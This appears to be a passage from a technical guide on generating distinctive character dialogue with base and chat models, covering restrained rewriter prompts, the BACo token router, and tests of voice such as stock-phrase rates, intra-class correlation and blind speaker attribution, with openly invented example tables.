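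The paraphrasing experiments in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* and *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* don't settle it either. Both started with text written by chat models, which already resembles what a rewriter would produce. Rewriting could remove more from a base model's draft, particularly one full of fragments and slang.

### Three instructions for the ferry pilot

How much a rewriter changes a draft depends heavily on the instructions in the prompt. Baines's draft was "I've left. Boat's just catching up. There was a bride in the locker for less than that, so you can see how it is with sand." Its faults are the bride in the locker and the baffling remark about sand. The rewrites below are invented but typical of what such instructions produce.

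| Instruction | Rewritten line | Words kept from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fix contradictions only | "I've left. Boat's just catching up. There was a bride sick in the locker for less than that, so you can see how it is with sand." | 26 of 27 |
| Fix grammar and logic | "I've already decided to leave, although the boat is still here. A bride was once sick in the locker because I waited, so I don't wait any more." | 7 of 28 |
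| Improve the line | "You've missed it by two minutes, and the tide won't wait for either of us. The last time I held this boat, we spent half the night on a sandbar with a seasick bride. Come back tomorrow and I'll see you across." | 3 of 42 |

Fixing only contradictions costs the line nothing, but it leaves in the remark about sand, which is confusing without contradicting anything.

The instruction to fix grammar and logic does more damage than its wording suggests. The joke is illogical, since Baines can't have left if the boat is still there, so the rewriter explains it away. It also replaces the clipped "Boat's" with a full clause and has Baines give a reason for her rule, which she wouldn't bother giving a stranger.

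The "improved" line is fluent and easy to follow, and many readers would choose it over the draft. But Baines now effectively apologises, tells a complete anecdote and offers to help tomorrow, which are the assistant habits the writer used a base model to avoid. A judge model would probably score this version highest of the three, so a builder who tunes the instruction to raise that score is likely to get lines like this one.

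The best repair is to delete everything after the second sentence, which leaves "I've left. Boat's just catching up," all in the base model's words.

### Rules for a restrained rewriter

BARE rewrites every draft, but a dialogue builder should send the rewriter only drafts that have a specific fault and are worth saving. "Ramp's up. Half six tomorrow." has nothing wrong with it and can only get worse. The screening step has usually identified the fault already, so the prompt can state it:

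```
You will see a scene, a list of facts, a line for BAINES and one fault
in that line. Remove the fault and change nothing else.
If deleting words is enough, only delete.
Otherwise add or replace three words at most.
Keep her fragments, her rudeness and anything she leaves unexplained,
unless that is the fault.
If you can't do this, answer NONE.

Fault: the passenger can't know what she means about sand.
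```

Deleting comes first because it can't introduce the chat model's vocabulary. A rewriter could still delete every insult, but that is easy to spot by comparing the two versions. The option to answer "NONE" matters for the same reason it does for a selector. A draft that needs ten new words should go back to the base model for another attempt.

Software can enforce the limit by comparing the rewrite with the draft, counting the words in the rewrite that don't come from the draft in the same order, and rejecting any rewrite with more than three. The invented lines above would score 1, 21 and 39. Even rewrites with low counts should go through the fact check again, because adding "not" can reverse a line's meaning.

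Any examples in the prompt should be lines by the same character. It also helps to show the rewriter a faulty line next to a minimal correction, because chat models follow instructions like "change nothing else" loosely.

Before using a rewriter on thousands of drafts, a builder can test it on fifty of the character's best lines by asking it to fix a fault they don't have and counting how many it changes. If "Owed me a winch" comes back as "He owed me a winch", the instruction is still too loose. The builder should also save the original of every edited draft, in order to undo the rewriting if the finished characters sound alike.

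### Switching models between words

BACo, from Wang and colleagues, has no separate editing stage. A base model and its own chat version write one text together, and a small program called a router decides which of them writes the next word. If c is the text so far and y is a possible next token, the probability of y is

P(y | c) = w · P_base(y | c) + (1 − w) · P_chat(y | c)

where w is always 0 or 1. The router therefore never blends the two models' predictions. It can switch only between words, so one model never has to finish a word that the other started.

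The probability router sets w to 1, which gives the word to the base model, when

max P_base(y | c) < γ

The left side is the probability of the base model's most likely next token, and γ is a threshold between 0 and 1. When that probability is low, many continuations are plausible, and the base model can add variety without much risk. At γ = 0 the chat model writes everything, and at γ = 1 the base model writes nearly everything. A user can set the balance between variety and polish with this one number, much like setting a temperature.

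Suppose γ is 0.5 and the line so far is "Boat's just". If the base model's most probable next word is "leaving", at 15%, the base model writes the next word and might sample "catching". It might then give "up" a probability of 90%, so the chat model writes the next word. That word will probably also be "up", because the two models' predictions match for most words.

The function-word router chooses between the models by grammar instead. The chat model writes function words such as "the", "and" and "if", and the base model writes only when both models propose a content word, such as a noun or a verb. Wang and colleagues chose this rule partly because earlier research suggested that base and chat models differ most often on stylistic tokens, including function words and formatting. Giving those tokens to the chat model keeps the style coherent.

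That is a drawback when writing a character. Baines, for example, drops her articles. If the base model proposes "Boat's" and the chat model proposes "The", the router uses the chat model's word, and she says "The boat's just catching up." The chat model would gradually restore all the small words she leaves out, and she would stop sounding like herself.

Routers can also be combined. One applies the function-word rule first and then the probability rule to whatever is left. The best performer in the tests gave punctuation and formatting to the chat model and used the probability rule for everything else. (An appendix words these combined rules differently, in a way that would send almost every ordinary word to the base model. The main text and the pseudocode agree with the description here.)

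Two other BACo rules affect dialogue. The chat model always writes the first token, because a bad start can ruin the rest of the text. But in a four-word line, the first word may determine the rest, and a chat model could easily start Baines's line with "Sorry". The text also ends only where the chat model's top prediction is to end it, so a model that tends to add explanations can keep a curt character talking. For fiction, it is worth trying BACo without the first rule and with stop strings in place of the second.

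### What BACo's tests found

Wang and colleagues tested BACo mainly with Llama 3 8B and its chat version, generating ten outputs per prompt. They ran each method at a range of settings and plotted variety against quality, using 11 measures of variety and two of quality. They summarise the curves with two numbers, coverage and dominance. Coverage is the area under a method's curve. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high if the method does well across many settings. Dominance is the share of the best available trade-offs between variety and quality that come from that method.

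The paper's main result is a 21.3% joint improvement in variety and quality over the strongest alternatives that need no further training. The improvement varies a good deal between tasks, so the results for each task are more useful.

| Task and method | Coverage | Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat: chat model alone | 0.165 | 44.1% |
| WildChat: Nudging | 0.408 | 13.5% |
| WildChat: BACo | 0.463 | 38.0% |
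| Stories: chat model alone | 0.194 | 44.4% |
| Stories: Nudging | 0.199 | 8.1% |
| Stories: BACo | 0.271 | 20.3% |

Nudging is an earlier method in which a chat model inserts occasional tokens while a base model writes. On WildChat, the paper's dialogue task, BACo had the highest coverage, though its lead over Nudging was fairly small. The chat model had higher dominance than BACo. Wang and colleagues attribute the chat model's strength on measures of wording to high temperatures, which produce long, poor texts full of different words. On measures of meaning, BACo had the higher dominance, at 48.5% against the chat model's 29.1%.

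The models in this test were answering people's requests to a chatbot, so "dialogue" here means an assistant's replies. The story task, continuing the opening of a film synopsis, is closer to fiction, and BACo's results there were weaker. The paper says BACo outperformed all the alternatives, but its dominance was lower than that of either the chat model or the base model alone (27.2%), and Nudging had slightly better coverage on measures of meaning (0.194 against 0.174). BACo did vary where plot turns came and how the stories' emotions developed more than the chat model did at similar quality.

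The two measures of quality, a reward model's score and how predictable the text is to the chat model, both favour assistant-like text. A line that only Baines would say should do badly on both.

Two control experiments help explain where the gains come from. On a set of short open-ended prompts, two chat models sharing the writing scored 0.014 for coverage, while a base model paired with a chat model scored 0.474. As with BARE and tandem models, the variety has to come from a base model. The choice of router mattered much less. Switching at random scored 0.451, higher than the probability router (0.415) or the function-word router (0.401), although it did poorly on some measures of meaning.

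#### The human evaluation

Four expert annotators compared BACo with the chat model on the short prompts and on WildChat. They rated quality from 1 to 5 and chose which group of outputs was more varied and which was more creative.

| | Short prompts | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, chat model | 2.83 | 3.44 |
| Quality, BACo | 4.04 | 3.83 |
| BACo judged more varied overall | 79.0% | 63.9% |
| BACo judged more varied in format | 74.6% | 73.2% |
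| BACo judged more varied in content | 77.1% | 58.4% |
| BACo judged more creative | 79.6% | 61.8% |

These results are encouraging, especially for quality, because people usually prefer a chat model's answers to anything involving a base model. But the comparison may not have shown the chat model at its best. Its average reward score here was 5.93, close to BACo's 5.85, whereas it scored 7.62 in the paper's pilot. Some of the prompts were different, but the gap suggests that the researchers matched the two systems on quality, perhaps by running the chat model at a high temperature, which may have made its answers start to ramble.

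On WildChat, annotators noticed the extra variety more in format than in content. Format matters little in a line of speech, so the benefit for dialogue is probably closer to the 58% than to the 73%. The annotators agreed well about quality but only modestly about variety (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

#### Problems in longer scenes and short lines

The base model's share of the words was highest at the start of a text and fell as the text went on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' predictions become more certain as the context gets longer, so fewer words fall below the threshold. A character in a long scene might therefore start in her own voice and drift towards the assistant's. Wang and colleagues propose a threshold that changes with position, which a writer could approximate by raising γ for later turns.

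BACo also tends to stop too soon when γ is high. Asked for a joke, it once wrote "Here's one for ya." and stopped, apparently because the chat model couldn't continue from such a casual opening. The suggested remedy is to detect unusually short outputs and regenerate them. That filter would discard Baines's best lines, which are short, so a builder would need a different length limit for each character.

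#### Access and computing needs

The probability router needs the base model's next-token probabilities at every word. The function-word and punctuation routers don't, and Wang and colleagues say that such rules can work with models whose internals are hidden. But both models still have to continue sentences the other has partly written, and the rule about endings needs the chat model's top prediction. In practice, users have to run an open base model and its matching chat version on their own hardware. BARE doesn't require this, because its rewriter only takes in and returns text, so any hosted chat model will work.

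On one graphics card, BACo took 22.9 seconds per output and 29 gigabytes of memory, compared with 9.8 seconds and 15 gigabytes for the chat model alone. That is reasonable for a method that produces a finished text in one pass. A less obvious drawback is that BACo leaves no original draft. If a rewriter spoils a character, the builder can go back to what the base model wrote, but BACo mixes in the chat model's words from the start, so the builder can remove them only by generating the line again.

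## Testing whether the finished dialogue has distinct voices

Selectors and rewriters can both put assistant habits back into a dataset. A builder won't notice this by reading a few good lines, so the finished dialogue needs testing as a whole. This table lists the tests from quickest to most laborious.

| Order | Test | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Count assistant habits and stock phrases | Assuming that base drafts have kept clear of the assistant's style |
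| 2 | Compare variety between characters with variety within each | Taking random output for a varied cast |
| 3 | Name the speaker of anonymous lines | Taking different subjects for different voices |
| 4 | Compare whole sets of lines with human writing | Rewarding the most typical line every time |
| 5 | Train the same model on each version of the data | Choosing data that reads well but trains badly |

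### Assistant habits and stock phrases

People also agree, apologise and hedge, so a count means little without a human baseline. For the ferry play, the baseline could be dialogue from twenty radio plays or novels with a similar tone. The builder mixes the human and synthetic lines, has a chat model label them all without knowing which is which, and checks a sample by hand. Four rates cover most of the habits:

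- how often a character goes along with a request or proposal
- offers of help per 100 lines
- hedges, such as "perhaps" or "I think", per 1,000 words
- words spent on each fact or wish that the character conveys

The last rate measures over-explaining. In tests by Gul and colleagues, real users wrote a median of 34 words for each item of their goal, while GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 83.

The rates should also differ between characters. If Baines and a nervous deckhand both accept 60% of requests, the overall rate may match the scripts even though the two characters behave alike.

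Each project needs a new list of stock phrases to check for, because the well-known ones go out of date. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. The typical model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did before ChatGPT.

*Antislop* (2025) describes a way to build the list from the data. It compares how often words and two- or three-word phrases appear in a model's stories and in human writing, including Reddit fiction and old books from Project Gutenberg. For each phrase, the builder calculates

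r = (rate in the dataset) / (rate in human writing)

If "mind the step" appears 40 times in 100,000 words of the dataset and twice in 200,000 words of scripts, r is 40. It's best to count a phrase only once per scene, so that one repetitive scene can't put it on the list. A phrase that only Baines overuses may be part of her voice, but one that the whole cast overuses probably comes from the model.

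The human baseline has to be the same kind of writing as the text being tested. Roongta and colleagues found that every model used em dashes at least twelve times as often as people did, but their human texts were old emails, blogs, tweets and Discord messages. Published fiction uses many em dashes, so a comparison with novels would give a very different result.

They also had to abandon vocabulary as a measure. All 18 models used a wider range of words than people did in all four kinds of writing, so a rich vocabulary doesn't indicate that the author is human.

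Repeated openings are more informative. If N samples answer the same prompt and a share p of them begin with the same words, Roongta and colleagues' score is essentially

(p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

The subtraction is needed because even ten completely different openings give p = 0.1. If four of ten samples share an opening, the score is 0.33. They compared the first five words, but many of Baines's lines are shorter than that, so comparing the first two would work better for her.

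The names of minor characters are worth counting too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that "Elara" dominated stories by the Qwen and Gemma models it tracked. A single four-word opening began 2.7 to 4.4% of the median model's stories and 22% of the worst model's.

Medians are safer than averages because a few broken base-model drafts could get past screening and distort the average. In *SlopBench*, DeepSeek V4 Pro got the worst length score largely because of three rambling replies out of 1,120, although its typical reply was well within the limit.

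#### What AI-text detectors can do

Detectors look like a shortcut, but a "human" verdict is no sign that a base draft is good, because they mainly recognise the style of chat models. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found the same pattern with GPTZero and Pangram as Anand and colleagues did, and *SPADE* (2026) reports a similar weakness in its own detector. The average AUROC was 94.4 for three families of instruction-tuned models and 77.6 for their base versions. (AUROC is the chance, as a percentage, that the detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one.)

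Detectors can't rank chat models' styles either, since Pangram gave the same score to every text in Roongta and colleagues' sample.

Detectors are more useful for checking a rewriter. If a detector flags 5% of the drafts and 40% of the rewrites, the rewriter has added its own style. One line of dialogue is too short to test this way, so the builder should first join a character's lines into longer passages. Gul and colleagues joined each user's turns until they passed 100 words.

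### Variety between characters and within one

In a good cast, characters differ from each other more than each one varies from line to line. A high Vendi score doesn't show this. If every line in a dataset came from a random page of a random book, the dataset would score very high, but two lines by the same character would typically differ as much as two lines by different characters.

*Back in Style* (2026) measures this for simulated customers with

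gap = same − diff

where "same" is the average similarity among one customer's own conversations and "diff" is the average similarity between that customer's conversations and everybody else's. Both numbers are high because all the conversations are about customer service, so only the gap is informative. If it is zero or less, the measure can't tell that customer from the rest. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) makes much the same comparison using distances.

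*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses the intra-class correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in some feature of the text, such as sentence length, that comes from differences between characters. If each character has k lines,

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

W is the average variance within a character, and B is k times the variance of the characters' averages. The two invented datasets below give the word counts of three lines by each of two characters.

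| | Baines | Harbour master | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 3, 4, 5 | 14, 15, 16 | 0.98 |
| Second dataset | 3, 11, 25 | 2, 14, 20 | below 0 |

The second dataset has more than twice as much total variation, but none of it helps a reader tell the two apart. (An ICC below zero counts as zero.) In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Qwen3-4B had the highest average ICC over seven features, at 0.505. MiniMax-M2-Her had the lowest, at 0.166, so most of the variety in its writing was noise.

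A very high ICC isn't good either. If Baines says exactly four words every time, she is a caricature. *CML-Bench* (2025), a test for film scripts, combines a character's difference from the others with the similarity of that character's own lines. A character who kept repeating one peculiar sentence would score well on both measures. The builder should therefore report the variation within each character separately and compare it with that of characters in published plays.

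For either measure, every character should respond to the same situations, as in TalkMatrix's grid. Otherwise the smuggler's lines will resemble each other simply because they're all about crates.

### Naming the speaker

Even in matched situations, characters can seem distinct because of what they talk about. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024) tested whether software could tell the characters in English novels apart by their speech. Most characters had distinct voices, but the best models used meaning as well as style, so a test of voice has to hide what the characters are talking about.

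In a blind attribution test, a person or a classifier has to name the speaker from the style alone.

1. Collect 50 lines from each character, spread over the same ten situations.
2. Replace names, places and words that belong to one character's job or plot with a neutral placeholder.
3. Shuffle the lines and show them one at a time.
4. Give the reader a page of each character's speech from other scenes, and have them choose the speaker.

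"Owed me a winch" becomes "Owed me a THING", which still omits the grammatical subject, as Baines often does. Replacing whole phrases would remove the voice along with the topic.

If characters have catchphrases, the test needs a second run with those phrases removed. A pirate who says "shiver my timbers" in every line is easy to name, but may otherwise sound like everyone else. *RoleLLM* (2023), an early role-play project, chose film and television characters whom people could recognise from their words alone, and its selection prompt favoured those with a catchphrase or a strange way of speaking.

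Shuffling matters because the order of turns gives clues about who is speaking. In *Voices as Handles* (2026), a language model guessed the number of speakers in each of 120 conversations without speaker labels. It was exactly right for about 34% and within one for 72%. Counting speakers isn't the same as naming them, but a reader who sees a whole scene could use similar clues, such as who asked the last question.

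Some lines are too short to identify anyone, so a second version of the test can group five lines by the same unnamed speaker. *MP-Bench* (2026), a test for voice assistants in group conversations, used two similar versions to check its generated dialogue. In one, a model had to name the speaker of every line without any labels. In the other, the lines had consistent labels such as "Speaker1", and the model had to work out who each label referred to.

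With six characters, a random guess is right 17% of the time. If readers name 40% of 300 lines correctly, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. Running the same test on a published play provides a baseline, since even good dialogue won't reach 100%. *From stage to page* (2023) offers another baseline for plays, measuring how distinct one character's speech is from everyone else's by repeatedly drawing random samples of both.

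The wrong answers also show which characters sound too alike. If readers keep attributing the harbour master's lines to Baines, those two need more contrasting examples in their prompts.

#### Published attribution tests

The most thorough published version of this test is Merrill and Srivastava's *Point of Order* (2025). They simulated an American appeals court, a school board and a New Zealand district council, and trained classifiers on transcripts of the real speakers. Their "fool rate" is the share of a simulated person's lines that a classifier for that person labels as genuine. Attribution accuracy is the share of lines that another classifier assigns to the right speaker when choosing among all of them.

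Compared with prompting alone, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 72B on the transcripts raised the fool rate from 0.33 to 0.56 and attribution accuracy from 0.15 to 0.31. Attribution is harder because lines such as "I second that" could come from anyone on the council. It is also the better measure for a fictional cast, since a line that would suit every character doesn't help characterize any of them. Llama and GPT-OSS also improved, but the results varied so much between the three institutions that the size of the gains is uncertain.

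Merrill and Srivastava left out speakers whom the classifier couldn't reliably recognise in real transcripts. A builder should do the same with characters whom readers can't identify even from human-written lines.

*Beyond Dialogue* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used an easier test of fictional characters. GPT-4o read a whole conversation with the names masked and chose the character from four candidates. It was right 79 to 87% of the time for every model in the main comparison, and most of the differences between models were within the margin of error. This test is too easy to be much help in telling a good dataset from a mediocre one.

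### Judging whole sets instead of single lines

Many builders would rather show a judge two lines and ask which is better or more human. Suppose a judge rates four human lines 9, 7, 5 and 3 for how human they sound, and rates a model's line 8. The model wins three of the four comparisons, even if it writes that same line every time.

This is why Kang and colleagues discount the Turing test in which judges mistook a GPT model for the human about 70% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would have been right half the time, so these judges could distinguish them quite well but usually misidentified which was human.

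The same objection applies to Merrill and Srivastava's human evaluation. Crowdworkers shown a real excerpt next to a simulated one picked out the real one 45.5% of the time. Merrill and Srivastava conclude that the simulations were largely indistinguishable from real meetings, but the rate was 60% for GPT-OSS, 42% for Qwen and 36% for Llama. Unless the samples were very small, 36% suggests that workers noticed a difference and tended to take Llama's version for the real one.

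A chat model's ratings of dialogue can differ from human preferences. In Yu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o judged 67% of its own role-play conversations to be human, compared with 64% for a small Qwen2 model they had fine-tuned for role-play and 59% for a fine-tuned Mistral model. Human voters preferred the Qwen2 model to GPT-4o in 71% of comparisons, and the Mistral model to GPT-4o in 69%.

Voters chose the conversation they preferred, which was not necessarily the more human one. The gap between 67% and 64% is also within the margin of error. Still, GPT-4o's scores did not indicate how clearly people would favour the tuned models. Claude 3 Opus gave similar results as a judge, so GPT-4o's bias toward its own writing can't fully explain the mismatch.

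Kang and colleagues propose training a classifier to distinguish real replies from simulated ones, using a whole collection of each, and retraining it after every change to the generator. If the generator overuses one kind of line, the classifier learns to recognise it, even if the line sounds human. They advise against using semantic embeddings as input, since these mostly don't capture wording.

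To use this for fiction, a builder needs some human lines for the same characters and situations, or the classifier will learn the difference in subject instead. A few hundred may be enough to compare datasets with each other. The builder trains the classifier on some scenes and tests it on the rest, and an accuracy close to 50% is good. The input should include only the character's own lines. Gul and colleagues found that their classifier identified simulated conversations perfectly when they included the chatbot's side.

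Comparisons of whole sets can hide bad scenes. Gul and colleagues point out that a simulator can score well on average for staying on task and for sounding natural without producing a single conversation that does both. The builder should also count how many scenes pass every check.

### Training the same model on four datasets

If the dialogue is meant for training, the decisive test is to train copies of one model on four versions of the dataset. A chat model writes the first version, and a base model writes the second. The third contains drafts that a selector chose from the base model's pool, and the fourth contains rewritten drafts from the same pool.

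All four versions should have the same characters, situations, screening and number of words. A chat model's lines are usually longer, so matching the number of lines instead would give its student more text to learn from. Starting from a base model makes sense because any assistant habits in the trained copies will then mostly come from the data. Each version needs at least three training runs with different random seeds. If copies trained on the same data differ as much as copies trained on different data, the test can't show which version is best.

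The test also needs to control for how well the character descriptions fit the dialogue. Yu and colleagues sampled 800 scenes from an existing role-play dataset and found that 83.2% failed to match the character's description in personality, speaking style or some other respect. After they adjusted the descriptions in their own training data to fit each scene, the share of conversations in which their Qwen2 model matched its assigned profile on all five measures rose from 38% to 45%. Base drafts probably stray further from the description than a chat model's lines do. Unless the builder corrects the descriptions in all four versions, the base drafts may score worse because of that mismatch rather than because of their voices.

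After training, each copy plays every character in new scenes of about 40 turns, always with the same conversation partner. Four results matter:

- **Voice:** how often readers or a classifier can name the speaker. The classifier should learn the characters from human-written lines, since training it on one of the four datasets would favour that dataset.
- **Consistency:** whether the voice fades and whether the character contradicts established facts. Merrill and Srivastava compared attribution in the first and last tenth of each simulation. Their fine-tuned models often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on, possibly because the later turns looked more like the training data.
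- **Instruction following:** how often the character obeys a direction, such as keeping the cargo secret when someone asks twice.
- **Safety:** how often the character is abusive without provocation, and how the model answers harmful requests out of character.

None of the role-play studies discussed so far has made this four-way comparison. Zhu and colleagues compared chat-written, base-written and rewritten data for maths problems, but had no selected version. For fiction, Yu and colleagues came closest. They trained two small chat models on different versions of 3,552 scenes from novels and scripts, keeping the total amount of training data the same. But human authors wrote all the scenes, so the study had no chat-written version.

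Their results show why one measure isn't enough. Training on the scenes with their original descriptions raised Qwen2's win rate against GPT-4o among human voters from 38% to 64%, but the share of its conversations that GPT-4o judged coherent fell from 99% to 90%. Nine-tenths of the training data was ordinary small talk, so the novels and scripts may not account for all the gain.

#### An invented comparison

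The numbers in this table are invented. They describe four datasets for a cast of six, all screened the same way. For published scripts, readers identify the speaker of 55% of lines, and 5% of lines contain an assistant habit.

| Dataset | Vendi score (out of 8) | Speaker named | Lines with an assistant habit | Speaker named after training | Directions followed after training | Unprovoked abuse after training |
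|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-written | 3.4 | 30% | 28% | 24% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Base-written | 6.6 | 27% | 3% | 22% | 55% | 1.5% |
| Selected | 5.5 | 46% | 6% | 39% | 78% | 0.4% |
| Rewritten | 5.9 | 33% | 19% | 26% | 86% | 0.3% |

The base-written dataset is the most varied and has the fewest assistant habits, but its characters are no easier to recognise than the chat model's. Some of its drafts give a character another person's lines, and others turn the same short description into several different people. The student model trained on it learns these errors and fails to follow nearly half of its directions.

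The rewritten dataset also has a higher Vendi score than the selected one. Its scenes cover a wide range of events, but the rewriter gave the characters similar voices, and almost one line in five contains a habit typical of AI assistants.

The selected dataset is the best of the four for voice, both before and after training, but the student model trained on it still disobeys more than one direction in five. For a mystery game where a character mustn't reveal the murderer, the builder would have to add more scenes of people keeping secrets, then train and test again.
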